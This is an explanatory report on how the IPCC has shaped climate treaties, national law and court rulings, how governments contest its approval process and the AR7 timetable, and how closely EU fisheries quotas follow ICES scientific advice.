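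The United States therefore proposed an intergovernmental panel to reduce the uncertainty, gain time and prevent Tolba from controlling the process. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Our impact* similarly describes the panel as a first step that the US government could support. Pearce and Mahony (2023) argue more broadly that governments wanted to oversee the research because its consequences were so large.

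The World Meteorological Organization and UNEP founded the IPCC in 1988. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Climate Change Assessments* explains that governments agree on the scope of each assessment and elect its scientific leaders. Governments also approve each report's summary for policymakers.

Some officials supported the panel because they expected it to delay a treaty, but it probably made a treaty easier to reach. Governments that had nominated authors and approved the text could not easily dismiss the findings as the views of a few activists. O'Reilly, Vardy and De Pryck (2024) write in *Inside the IPCC* that the adoption of the same reports by virtually all governments is a necessary but not sufficient basis for political agreement. According to Hughes, Haas doubts that his own theory of epistemic communities fits the IPCC at all, because of the control governments have over the panel.

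### The 1992 convention and the Kyoto Protocol

The panel rushed to finish its first report in time for the 1990 session of the UN General Assembly. That December, the Assembly set up a committee to negotiate a treaty, and governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Provost points out that the Assembly had discussed climate change for several years but opened negotiations only after hearing the report. Bolin, the panel's chair, thought a convention in 1992 would have been unlikely without the report. Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations, said the panel had educated officials and made them more willing to negotiate. Ripert's account is probably more reliable, since Bolin was judging his own work.

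This is fairly strong evidence that the report helped start the negotiations, though the Assembly had already supported preparations for a convention in December 1989. There is only weak evidence that the report influenced what governments promised. The panel had calculated that stabilising carbon dioxide at its 1990 concentration would take an immediate cut in emissions of more than 60 per cent. The convention only set industrialised countries the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The negotiators paid relatively little attention to the panel's February 1992 update. Bolin thought the talks had become "purely political" by then.

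In April 1995, governments meeting in Berlin decided to negotiate binding emissions targets for industrialised countries. They relied on the panel's 1990 report and largely ignored a special report that it had just prepared for them. The panel did not complete its second full report, which concluded that the evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate", until that December. Two years later, in Kyoto, industrialised countries agreed to binding targets that together would cut their emissions by about 5 per cent from 1990 levels.

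The 1995 report may still have helped to change the American position. At a meeting in July 1996, the United States said for the first time that it would accept binding targets, and most ministers there endorsed the panel's findings. Issues in Science and Technology's *Climate Science and National Interests*, written before the 1997 Kyoto talks, says that growing scientific confidence and the new American position had changed the negotiations. Countries set the targets themselves by bargaining. The European Union agreed to a cut of 8 per cent and Japan to 6 per cent, while Australia was allowed to increase its emissions by 8 per cent. The United States agreed to a cut of 7 per cent but never ratified the protocol. The evidence that the 1995 report caused the Kyoto targets is therefore weak, although the report may have made them easier to agree on.

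### Why emissions have to reach net zero

The panel's fifth report, published in 2013 and 2014, contained a finding that was much easier to turn into a target. Around 2009, several research groups had shown that the warming from carbon dioxide depends almost entirely on the total amount that people have ever emitted, and very little on when they emitted it. The relationship is close to a straight line:

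warming from carbon dioxide ≈ 0.45°C × (total emissions in billions of tonnes ÷ 1,000)

The 0.45°C is the panel's best estimate from 2021, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. The line is nearly straight because two effects roughly cancel out. Each extra tonne in the air traps a little less heat than the one before, but the oceans and land absorb a smaller share of each new tonne emitted, so more of it stays in the air.

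A similar balance determines what happens when emissions stop. The deep ocean keeps warming for centuries and draws less heat from the surface as it warms, which pushes surface temperatures up. At the same time, the oceans and land keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which pushes temperatures down. As a result, temperatures stay roughly level for decades.

Halving emissions therefore only halves the speed of warming. Carbon dioxide adds about 0.18°C per decade at 40 billion tonnes a year, and would add about 0.09°C per decade at 20 billion tonnes for as long as those emissions continued. To stop this warming, people have to cut emissions to net zero, which means removing as much carbon dioxide from the air as they still add. Any temperature limit thus implies a fixed amount of carbon dioxide that the world can still emit, known as the carbon budget.

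Methane works differently because it breaks down in the air within a decade or so. Steady methane emissions keep temperatures higher than they would otherwise be but add fairly little further warming, so these emissions do not have to reach zero for temperatures to stabilise.

### The Paris Agreement and the 1.5°C goal

Article 4 of the Paris Agreement, adopted in December 2015, calls for a balance between emissions and removals of greenhouse gases in the second half of the century. Diplomats probably would not have written that clause without the research on cumulative carbon, which governments had accepted in the fifth report's summary for policymakers. The parties had also questioned experts, mostly from the panel, 13 times in the two years before Paris. The net-zero clause is therefore the best evidence of the panel's influence on any of the three treaties.

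The panel deserves much less credit for the rest of the agreement. Each country sets its own pledge, an arrangement that governments had been moving towards since 2009, when they failed in Copenhagen to agree on binding cuts for everyone. European environment ministers had already endorsed the 2°C limit in 1996.

The goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C came from the countries most at risk. Small island states had campaigned for it since at least 2009 because they expected sea-level rise at 2°C to threaten their survival. In 2010, governments agreed to review whether the 2°C limit was strict enough. The panel had not assessed 1.5°C in any depth, and its fifth report included very few scenarios that kept warming so low. Discussions with experts eventually supported the islands' argument, but the political demand came first. According to Provost, the goal surprised most scientists, and many thought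 it would be unethical to present 1.5°C as a plausible outcome.

The Paris conference then invited the panel to report in 2018 on the effects of 1.5°C of warming and on the emission paths that would limit warming to that level. The panel accepted, although there was little research to review. Researchers published only a few papers on 1.5°C before 2015, but about 25 in 2017 and about 215 in 2018. Many of these researchers hoped that the panel would include their work. In this case, governments had at least as much influence on the science as it had on them.

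### What the 2018 report found

The panel's *Global Warming of 1.5°C*, published in October 2018, estimated that warming had already reached about 1°C and would probably pass 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the same rate. It projected that some systems would suffer much more at 2°C than at 1.5°C. For example, the world would lose 70 to 90 per cent of its warm-water coral reefs at 1.5°C and more than 99 per cent at 2°C.

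The most influential numbers described how quickly carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall:

| | 1.5°C, with little or no overshoot | Below 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2030, compared with 2010 | about 45% lower | about 25% lower |
| Year of net-zero carbon dioxide | around 2050 | around 2070 |

A rough calculation shows where a date near 2050 comes from. The panel estimated that from 2018 onwards the world could emit another 580 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C, and annual emissions were about 42 billion tonnes. If emissions fall in a straight line to zero over *T* years, the total is 42 × *T* ÷ 2. This equals 580 when *T* is about 28, so emissions would reach zero around 2046. For a two-in-three chance the budget was 420 billion tonnes, which gives 20 years. In the models, emissions could reach zero somewhat later because many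 included faster cuts at the start or removal of carbon dioxide from the air afterwards.

One of these paths had very low energy demand and needed only forests and other land to remove carbon. Another used fossil fuels for longer and made up for it later by burning crops for energy and storing the carbon dioxide underground. Growing those crops would take up huge areas of land. The panel recommended none of the paths. Provost thinks it was more honest than in its previous report, which had made large-scale removal look feasible without making the consequences clear to non-specialists.

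Four governments kept the 2018 climate conference from welcoming the report, but its figures appeared in a treaty decision three years later. The Glasgow Climate Pact of 2021 recognises that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reaching net zero around mid-century. *Climate science as foundation for global climate negotiations* (Forster, Pirani and colleagues, 2023) traces these and other passages of the pact to the panel. One author worked for the British government unit that ran the Glasgow conference, so the paper may overstate the conference's success, but readers can check the pact's wording against the report.

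Forster and colleagues also emphasise a report that the panel published three months before Glasgow. It probably added urgency, but the 45 per cent figure was already three years old. This fits Provost's conclusion that throughout the panel's history negotiators have relied on findings they had time to absorb and made little use of reports that arrived just before a meeting.

### From the report to British law

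Britain's 2019 net-zero law is probably the best-documented case of a country changing its law after the 2018 report. The Climate Change Act 2008 required Britain to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 80 per cent between 1990 and 2050. It also created the Climate Change Committee, an independent body that advises the government. Ministers can change the 2050 target only if there have been significant developments in climate science or in international law or policy. They have to obtain the committee's advice first, and if they depart from it they must publish their reasons. The Act thus gave scientific findings a way into British law, and the government used it within nine months:

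1. The panel published its report on 8 October 2018.
2. On 15 October the British, Scottish and Welsh governments asked the committee whether they should change their targets.
3. On 2 May 2019 the committee recommended that Britain reach net zero by 2050. It put the annual cost in 2050 at 1 to 2 per cent of GDP, the same as Parliament had accepted for the 80 per cent target in 2008.
4. The House of Commons approved the new target on 24 June without a vote, and it became law three days later.

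Britain's Climate Change Committee says the science assessed by the panel has underpinned its advice on emissions targets. But the British target is stricter because it covers all greenhouse gases, while the panel's date of 2050 applied only to carbon dioxide and to the world as a whole. The committee chose the stricter target partly because it thought a rich country with high past emissions should do more than the average, a judgement about fairness that the panel had left to others.

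Britain would probably have adopted a net-zero target eventually without the report. In March 2016 an energy minister told Parliament that the question was "not whether but how" to put the Paris goal of net zero into law. Sweden passed a net-zero law in 2017, and in April 2018 the British government said it would ask for the committee's advice once the panel had reported. Other pressures grew in the spring of 2019. There were large climate protests in London, and Theresa May, who was about to leave office as prime minister, wanted a legacy. The report mainly contributed a specific date and solid legal grounds for changing the target.

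New Zealand's law follows the report even more closely. In November 2019 its parliament set a target of cutting methane from farming and waste by 24 to 47 per cent by 2050, a range taken directly from the report's 1.5°C pathways. But in October 2025 the government announced that it would lower the target to between 14 and 24 per cent.

The British system also puts pressure on governments after they set a target. The UK Government's *Responding to the Climate Change Committee's (CCC) 2023 Annual Progress Report* (2023) is one of the formal replies that ministers must present to Parliament. In 2022 the High Court found that the government's net-zero strategy breached the Act because it did not quantify the effects of individual policies. The court ordered a new version by March 2023, as Climate Action Tracker's *United Kingdom* (2023) recounts. This is close to practical authority, though the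 national committee holds more of it than the IPCC does. More than 30 countries now have a similar advisory body, but not all have comparable legal powers.

Parliament can revoke these powers. In October 2025 the Conservative Party, which had introduced the net-zero target, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act. It is also unclear how much of the science most politicians have absorbed. The Tyndall Centre's *MPs and public overestimate time left for climate action, study finds* reports that British MPs think there is more time to act than the panel's findings suggest.

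### How courts have used the panel's figures

Courts have given some of the panel's figures legal force its authors did not intend. The first major example is from the Netherlands, where the Urgenda Foundation, an environmental group, sued the government in 2013 for doing too little about climate change.

In 2015 a district court in The Hague ordered the Dutch government to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent between 1990 and 2020, the low end of a range in the panel's fourth report, from 2007. According to the report, industrialised countries as a group would have to cut their emissions by 25 to 40 per cent over that period to have a reasonable chance of keeping warming below 2°C. The Dutch government had once planned a 30 per cent cut but had since lowered its target, and at the time of the ruling it was on course for 14 to 17 per cent. The Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019.

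The panel's range of 25 to 40 per cent applied to a group of countries, so the judges needed two further steps to derive a duty for the Netherlands. They held that the European Convention on Human Rights obliges the state to protect people from dangerous climate change. They also pointed out that governments, including the Dutch one, had repeatedly cited the range at climate conferences, which made it a widely accepted standard. The court then chose the lowest figure in the range, so that it could not easily be accused of making policy. Dutch emissions in 2020 were about 25 per cent below 1990, but the pandemic and a mild winter helped, so only part of the reduction can be credited to the ruling.

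At the initiative of Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, what international law requires states to do about climate change. Before the hearings, the judges met with experts who had written the panel's reports. The court's unanimous advisory opinion of 23 July 2025 treats those reports as the best available science.

In its opinion, the court concluded that 1.5°C had become the parties' primary goal, although the Paris Agreement commits them to hold warming "well below" 2°C and only to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C. It relied on decisions that governments adopted in Glasgow in 2021 and in Dubai in 2023, which drew on the panel's comparison of the two levels of warming. It also found that states do not have complete freedom over their pledges, which must reflect their highest possible ambition and be able to contribute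 adequately to the goal. A state that breaches its obligations may have to pay compensation.

This opinion is itself advisory, so no state has to obey it, but national courts may follow it and campaigners can cite it against governments. It is too early to know whether it has changed any country's emissions.

### Targets have outrun emissions cuts

The case for the panel's influence is much weaker when judged by countries' emissions. By mid-2024, countries responsible for about 82 per cent of global emissions had adopted some form of net-zero pledge. Yet global greenhouse gas emissions rose by 2.3 per cent that year to a record 57.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, according to UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025*. The Global Carbon Project, an international research group, estimated that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record 38.1 billion tonnes in 2025. That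 is more than a tenth above their 2010 level, whereas in the 2018 report's 1.5°C pathways, total carbon dioxide emissions fall to 45 per cent below their 2010 level by 2030.

National pledges also fall short of the goal. UNEP calculated that emissions in 2035 would have to be 55 per cent below 2019 levels to be consistent with 1.5°C, but that the pledges would cut them by only about 15 per cent. Fully implementing the pledges would lead to 2.3 to 2.5°C of warming this century, and existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C. The Paris Agreement's main response to this is the global stocktake, a review of collective progress every five years that uses the panel's reports. Countries are supposed to take the results into account, but the review cannot tighten anyone's pledge, so it links expert advice to national obligations much more weakly than an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol does.

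Emissions might have risen faster without the panel, so their rise does not prove that it had no effect. The outlook has improved since governments adopted the Paris Agreement, when projections based on existing policies pointed to 3 to 3.5°C of warming. Some of that improvement comes from climate policies, and some from the falling cost of solar panels, wind turbines and batteries. These causes are hard to separate, because subsidies in Germany, China and elsewhere, motivated partly by concern about climate change, helped bring the costs down. Even in Britain, emissions were more than 40 per cent below their 1990 level before the 2018 report, largely because power stations had switched from coal to gas and renewables.

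## How governments contest control of the climate panel

Governments run the climate panel jointly and decide by consensus, so a few determined members can delay decisions. Members have had more reason to do this since treaty negotiators, parliaments and courts began to use the panel's figures. Governments have fought over what a summary should include, how warmly a conference should receive a report and, since 2024, when the next reports should appear.

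### Line-by-line approval

A full assessment has three main reports, one each on physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation, meaning ways to cut emissions. Each can exceed 1,000 pages, so most officials read only the summary for policymakers. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) describes three rounds of review before approval. The whole process runs roughly as follows:

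1. Governments agree on the report's outline and nominate authors. The panel's elected scientific leaders choose among the nominees.
2. The authors write a first draft, and other experts review it.
3. Experts and governments review a second draft, together with a draft of the summary.
4. Governments comment on the final draft of the summary, and the authors revise it again.
5. Government delegates and leading authors meet for about a week and go through the summary one sentence at a time. Any delegation can object. Small groups work on disputed passages and bring new wording back to the full meeting.
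6. Once nobody objects to any line, governments have approved the summary. They accept the long report behind it as a whole, without editing its sentences.

Authors can refuse any change to a summary that contradicts the underlying report, but they cannot stop governments from removing a finding. According to the 2014 mitigation report, emissions grew by 2.2 per cent a year between 2000 and 2010, compared with 1.3 per cent a year over the previous three decades. The authors could have refused a delegate's request to describe this growth as slowing, but they could only have argued against a request to remove the sentence from the summary.

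Approval makes findings hard to disown because every government has had the chance to object to every line. A minister who later calls a finding alarmist has to explain why the country's own delegates accepted it. Negotiators also have less room to reopen the science during treaty talks. Some governments do challenge findings during the approval session. In 2013 Saudi Arabia contested key findings of the physical science report and then backed off, according to Harlan and Friedman's New York Times article *Timing of Climate Science Reports Ignites a Hot Fight at U.N. Talks* (2026).

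### The figures removed in 2014

Delegates met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve the summary of the panel's mitigation report. The draft included figures that sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups. The figures showed that upper-middle-income countries, above all China, had produced most of the growth in emissions since 2000.

Several developing countries objected to charts that grouped countries by income. The 1992 climate convention divides countries into an industrialised group, which has to take the lead in cutting emissions, and everyone else. Negotiators were already working on what became the Paris Agreement, and the charts could suggest a new dividing line that put China and Brazil among the countries expected to do more.

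Delegates took the figures out because they could not agree on how to group countries. The authors could refuse false statements, but that power did not help them here because the dispute was not about whether the data were correct. The figures stayed in the full report and in its technical summary, a longer text that governments do not edit line by line.

The Harvard economist Robert Stavins, who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, lost much of his section of the summary in the same week. In an open letter to the leaders of the mitigation group, he complained that governments had deleted almost three-quarters of the text because they would approve only what made no government uncomfortable. He thought the result should be called a summary "by" policymakers rather than "for" them. David Victor, another of the report's authors, and two colleagues argued in the journal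 Science that analysts needed to take the grouping of countries seriously, since emissions and their causes differ so much from country to country.

Other authors defended what had happened. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha replied in the same issue that no way of grouping countries is neutral. Sorting by current income emphasises recent growth in Asia, while adding up emissions since 1850 emphasises Europe and North America. They thought authors should prepare for such objections. Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the group's leaders, and his colleague Jan Minx compared scientists to mapmakers and governments to navigators. They thought the approval session was worthwhile despite its drawbacks because scientists and governments have to work together.

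The grouping was a political choice as well as a scientific one, as the defenders argued. That was a reason to show several groupings side by side, yet the delegates ended up with none. Readers can rely on what an approved summary states, but it may leave out something important.

The episode also illustrates the trade-off Clark and colleagues found between legitimacy and the other two judgments. Governments worried about the income groups could accept the final text as fair, but it was less relevant to anyone deciding which countries should cut emissions fastest, probably the main question in the negotiations at the time.

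### Four governments and the word "welcome"

The panel's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming went through the same approval process in South Korea that October. The United States joined the consensus but said that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. At the annual climate conference in Katowice, Poland, two months later, small island states and many others wanted the conference to "welcome" the report. Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "take note" of it. The meeting needed consensus, so it dropped the paragraph about the report.

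The State Department said the United States was willing to note the report and thank the scientists, but that welcoming the report would mean endorsing it. The other three governments were less explicit. All four countries are large producers of oil or gas. If the conference endorsed the report, other governments could judge national pledges against its 45 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2030.

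This fear was reasonable, because the Dutch courts and the International Court of Justice have relied on what governments said or agreed at climate conferences.

The four governments gained little. The conference's final decision welcomed the "timely completion" of the report and invited countries to use it, and three years later the Glasgow conference adopted the 45 per cent figure. Still, the dispute shows a limit of line-by-line approval, which made the findings hard to contest as science but did not oblige any government to accept their implications.

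### Six sessions without a timetable

The dispute over the seventh assessment began in January 2024. At a session in Istanbul, governments agreed to publish the final synthesis in 2029 but could not agree when to publish the three main reports, according to Keating's *Q&A* (2026) for Carbon Brief, a climate news organisation. They failed again to set those dates in Sofia later that year. The next session, in Hangzhou in February 2025, ran more than 30 hours over time, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *62nd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-62)* (2025). In Lima that October, a compromise with longer timelines did not change either side's position, according to the Bulletin's *63rd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-63)* (2025). Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history* (2025) quotes a description of "once-routine" issues becoming contentious.

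The disagreement is about the second global stocktake, which ends at the climate conference in November 2028 and is meant to guide countries' next pledges. The panel has known since at least 2017 that its cycle of about seven years does not match the stocktake's five-year cycle. In *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, written for the advocacy group Third World Network, Bomzan (2026) says the panel considered shortening its cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with an update halfway, or keeping it at seven and writing special reports for the stocktake. The task group that studied these options deadlocked.

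The sixth attempt came in Addis Ababa in October 2026. Jim Skea, the British scientist who chairs the panel, had warned that reports could be ready by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the timetable before the end of 2026. Delegates started with three options, expanded them to seven and then cut them to four:

| | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
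| Option 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| Option 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| Option 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| Option 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The four options differ less than one might expect from the argument over them. All four put the physical science report in spring 2028, so the dispute is only about the timing of the impacts and mitigation reports. The first and third options differ by nine months for the impacts report and ten months for the mitigation report.

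Even under the fastest options, the reports would have come too late for much of the stocktake, because its technical phase, in which experts and officials review the evidence, ends in June 2028. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed finishing all three reports by April, but the chair wrote in a paper that publication before June was no longer feasible. Under the first and fourth options, the mitigation report would come out only one or two months before the final conference. Provost found that negotiators have made little use of reports that arrived just before a meeting, so the 2028 dates may bring less benefit than their supporters hope.

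Delegates chose none of the options. Skea suspended the session on its last evening, after it had overrun and many delegations from the poorest countries and small island states had to leave (Varadhan, *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal*, Reuters, 2026). Governments also failed to agree on a budget, which left the panel with a "serious funding crisis", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the session.

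### More time, or reports in time

India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya have been among the main supporters of a slower schedule. They are mainly concerned about who can take part. The panel selected its authors only in August 2025, so finishing everything in 2028 would leave them about three years. Reviews of the three reports would overlap with each other and with climate negotiations. The same few people in a small ministry may have to read every draft, while a rich country can assign a team to each. India also argues that the panel exists to inform the world about climate change in general, and should not organise its work around one treaty's review. Saudi Arabia objected to a plan "driven by the political priorities of a select group".

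The European Union, many other developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports in 2028. They argue that governments should not base their next pledges on research the panel assessed in 2021 and 2022. The scientists leading the reports also advise 2028. Governments routinely followed such advice on timing in earlier assessments, according to *FNs klimapanel stopper ikke opp* (Øvrebø, 2026), a report in the Norwegian magazine Energi og Klima.

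Supporters of the faster schedule suspect the other side of trying to keep inconvenient findings out of the stocktake. Former US Vice-President Al Gore accused Saudi Arabia of trying to destroy the panel for this purpose. Three delegates told Climate Home, a news website, that China and some other higher-income developing countries feared the findings would put them under more pressure to cut emissions. These accusations come from opponents, and the delegates were anonymous, but the accusation against Saudi Arabia fits its economic interests as a large oil exporter.

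They fit Kenya much less well. Patricia Nying'uro, its representative to the panel, told Harlan and Friedman that Kenya's position "comes down to capacity, not politics". Attendance at the March 2026 session in Bangkok supports the general point. Only 106 of the panel's 195 member countries went, and some with limited resources stayed away because the timetable was not on the provisional agenda. Saudi Arabia, India, China and Russia were among those who insisted on discussing the timetable there, and Saudi Arabia warned that waiting until October could leave the panel without a budget. This suggests that they were not only trying to avoid a decision.

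Two facts weaken the capacity argument. The least developed countries and small island states, which have the fewest officials to review drafts, mostly prefer the faster schedule. They seem to think that having the reports in time is worth the extra strain. Climate Analytics (2025), a research institute, also points out that for the first time more than half of the people writing the three reports come from developing countries and economies in transition. The faster schedule would therefore not leave the writing to rich countries, though this does not help overworked ministries with their reviews.

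The voting rule matters more than governments' motives. When a panel needs consensus to set a date, governments that want a later one can get it by continuing to disagree. Germany and France wanted the minutes of past sessions to record who had said what, which would have made blocking more visible. Saudi Arabia opposed counting the speakers on each side, and India argued that the numbers do not matter in a body that works by consensus. The panel also could not agree on the minutes in Bangkok.

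### A budget for 2027

By November the argument had spread to the annual climate conference in Antalya, Turkey. Diana Acconcia, a senior European Commission official, warned there that governments might not be able to agree on other matters while the dispute continued. The panel's session resumed online in early December.

Early on 4 December governments approved a 2027 budget of about 10 million Swiss francs ($11.7 million), according to an AFP story in the Costa Rican newspaper La Nación, *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas*. A French diplomatic source told AFP that opponents of the 2028 date had first proposed a partial budget that would have limited the panel's work. They gave way when countries from five continents opposed them and China changed its position. If this account is right, China was willing to slow the panel's work but not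 to stop it.

Governments put off the timetable again, to a session in Singapore in March 2027. Skea called the talks constructive. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the panel's press release "optimistic" and even "misleading", since work would continue only under very difficult conditions. If Skea's earlier warning was correct, the deferral has made it unlikely that all three reports will be ready for the stocktake. The governments that wanted more time would then have got it without the panel agreeing to their dates.

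### The American withdrawal

The United States instead stopped taking part. In February 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a review of American membership of all international organisations. In the resulting memorandum of 7 January 2026, printed in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), he directed federal agencies to leave 66 bodies "as soon as possible". The 66 include the climate panel, the 1992 climate convention, the intergovernmental biodiversity panel, the International Union for Conservation of Nature and the International Law Commission, which advises the General Assembly. In a fact sheet quoted in JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026), the White House accused many of these bodies of promoting "radical climate policies, global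 governance, and ideological programs".

The climate panel has no formal procedure for leaving. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the withdrawal explains that any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization can take part, and that a country that wants to leave just stops participating. The withdrawal memorandum lists neither organisation, so a later president could send delegates back without negotiating anything.

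In practice the United States had stopped participating almost a year earlier. Its officials did not attend the Hangzhou session in February 2025, the first the country had missed since the panel was founded in 1988, and they also missed the Lima session. NASA ended the contract for the staff who supported the mitigation group and abolished the post of chief scientist, held by the group's co-chair, Kate Calvin. The government nominated no authors for the seventh assessment and paid nothing into the panel's budget in 2025.

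American scientists have largely kept working. Carbon Brief counted 55 authors at American institutions across the three main reports. Universities in the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC have observer status and can nominate experts directly, and philanthropic funders have helped cover travel that the government used to pay for. The government will have no say over the wording of the summaries as long as it stays away, so it has given up the most direct means of softening findings it dislikes.

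The money is harder to replace. The United States has provided about 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history, or about $67 million. That is more than four times as much as the European Union, the next-largest direct contributor, has given. When the first Trump administration cut its payments in 2017, other countries made up the difference. This time the panel was already spending more than it received, and in March 2026 the head of UNEP warned that the panel's trust fund would soon run out if this continued.

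The withdrawal may also have made agreement harder. One negotiator told Harlan and Friedman that the United States used to be a "mediating influence" and that no other country had taken over the role. But the withdrawal did not cause the deadlock, because governments had already failed twice in 2024 to agree on a timetable, before the Trump administration took office.

### Why the timetable became worth fighting over

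The panel had set timetables for six assessments without a comparable dispute. This dispute may have arisen because the current timetable is more compressed, or because governments have now seen what a stocktake can lead to. The first stocktake, which drew on the panel's sixth assessment, ended in Dubai in December 2023, where countries agreed for the first time to transition away from fossil fuels. The deadlock over the timetable began the following month. The timing alone is weak evidence of a connection, and some of the governments that want more time may simply need it. But a government that expects the next stocktake to produce a similar agreement has an obvious reason to care which reports are available when it ends.

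Linking the panel's reports to the stocktake makes them more relevant to a decision, but it also gives states that dislike the likely decision a reason to interfere with the panel. Interfering is often easier than contesting the findings, since a government can block a date or a budget without disputing the science.

The ozone panels are better protected against this kind of delay because the Montreal Protocol sets the deadline for their assessments, and a few parties cannot postpone it just by withholding consent. The Paris Agreement sets the dates of the stocktake but leaves the climate panel to set its own timetable, and any determined group of governments on the panel can delay it.

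## Fishing quotas: how often ministers follow scientific advice

Unlike the climate panel's reports, fisheries advice for the north-east Atlantic comes out every year, in time for governments to set the next year's catch limits. For each fish stock, scientists name a tonnage that fleets should not exceed, and a few months later governments set a legal limit in the same unit. This makes fisheries the best case for measuring a consultative body's influence, although the results are harder to interpret than they look.

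The scientific advice comes from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental organisation. Its working groups consist mostly of scientists from national fisheries institutes, as GEOMAR's *Why Europe's fisheries management needs a rethink* explains. ICES cannot set quotas. It advises the governments and fisheries commissions that ask it to, including the EU, the UK, Norway and Iceland.

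### From a stock estimate to an advised catch

The work involves hundreds of scientists, according to ICES (2025), and goes roughly as follows:

1. Scientists sample catches in ports and on fishing vessels, and run their own surveys at sea. For mackerel they also count eggs and track tagged fish.
2. A working group uses these data in a model that estimates how many adult fish there are and how heavily fleets are fishing them.
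3. The group compares the results with reference points, which mark how small a stock can safely become and how heavily fleets can fish it.
4. It forecasts what would happen to the stock under different catches.
5. A separate group drafts the advice, and ICES's Advisory Committee approves it.

The usual aim is maximum sustainable yield, the largest average catch that fleets can take over the long term without running the stock down.

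ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025) shows how this works for one stock. ICES estimated that there were 2.74 million tonnes of spawning mackerel in 2025. In a healthy stock, fleets could fish at a rate of 0.191, which would remove about 17 per cent of the fish in the main age groups in a year if nothing else killed them. Below 4.12 million tonnes, ICES reduces the rate in proportion:

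fishing rate = 0.191 × (2.74 ÷ 4.12) ≈ 0.127

That rate would have allowed a catch of 299,010 tonnes in 2026. But the stock was also below a second threshold of 3.07 million tonnes, under which mackerel may no longer reproduce well. ICES therefore applied a stricter rule and advised a catch of 174,357 tonnes, the amount that would give the stock an even chance of being back above this threshold in 2027. This was 70 per cent less than it had advised for 2025.

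That figure is less precise than it looks, because fish aged two and three would make up more than 40 per cent of the spawning stock in 2027, and ICES had to assume how many of them there would be.

### How ministers decide, and how to measure the gap

The European Commission uses the advice to propose total allowable catches, which are legal limits on the tonnage fleets may take from each stock. In November 2026, for example, it proposed a 15 per cent cut for sole in the Bay of Biscay and a 22 per cent increase for anglerfish in Iberian waters, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposes sharp reductions in catches for vulnerable fish stocks by 2027* (2026). The EU negotiates with its neighbours over limits for shared stocks. Fisheries ministers then settle the EU's quotas in private each December.

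Each EU country receives a fixed percentage of every quota, based on what its fleet caught in the past. A minister who wants more fish for the national fleet therefore has to argue for a higher total or get another country to give up some of its share.

The usual measure of how closely governments follow the advice is:

gap = (quota − advice) ÷ advice

For mackerel in 2025, ICES advised a catch of no more than 576,958 tonnes, but governments declared quotas totalling 760,714 tonnes, about 32 per cent above that limit.

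The formula fails when scientists advise no fishing, because it would have to divide by zero. CMScoms' *North Sea cod quota negotiations ignore scientific advice for zero catch* (2025) reports that ICES advised a zero catch of North Sea cod for 2026, but the EU, the UK and Norway agreed on 14,034 tonnes. Some researchers have recorded such cases as 100 per cent above advice.

Averages also depend on how researchers weight the stocks. Suppose ministers set a quota of 200 tonnes for a small stock when the advice was 100, and 110,000 tonnes for a large one when the advice was 100,000. The gaps are 100 and 10 per cent, and their simple average is 55 per cent. Adding up the tonnages first gives a gap of about 10 per cent. Quota areas also rarely match the areas that ICES assesses, and the UK Government's *Assessing the sustainability of fisheries catch limits negotiated by the UK* warns that this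 leaves the comparison between quotas and advice open to interpretation.

### What happened over several decades

*Fisheries mismanagement* (O'Leary, Smart and colleagues, 2011) compared quotas with scientific advice for 11 stocks between 1987 and 2011. Ministers exceeded the advice in 68 per cent of decisions, and the quotas they adjusted averaged 33 per cent above it. The 2002 reform of EU fisheries policy made no visible difference.

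*Landing the blame* (Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues, 2016), a larger study, is more encouraging. It covers about 3,000 EU quota decisions for 47 species from 2001 to 2015, and compares roughly half of the decisions with ICES advice. On average, ministers set quotas 20 per cent above the advice, but the gap fell from 33 per cent in 2001 to 7 per cent in 2015. These percentages are based on combined tonnages, with any quota below the advice counted as a gap of zero.

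Ministers set about seven in ten quotas above the scientific advice throughout, but they came to exceed it by less. Counting only how often governments comply would miss this change, which probably matters more for the fish than the compliance rate does.

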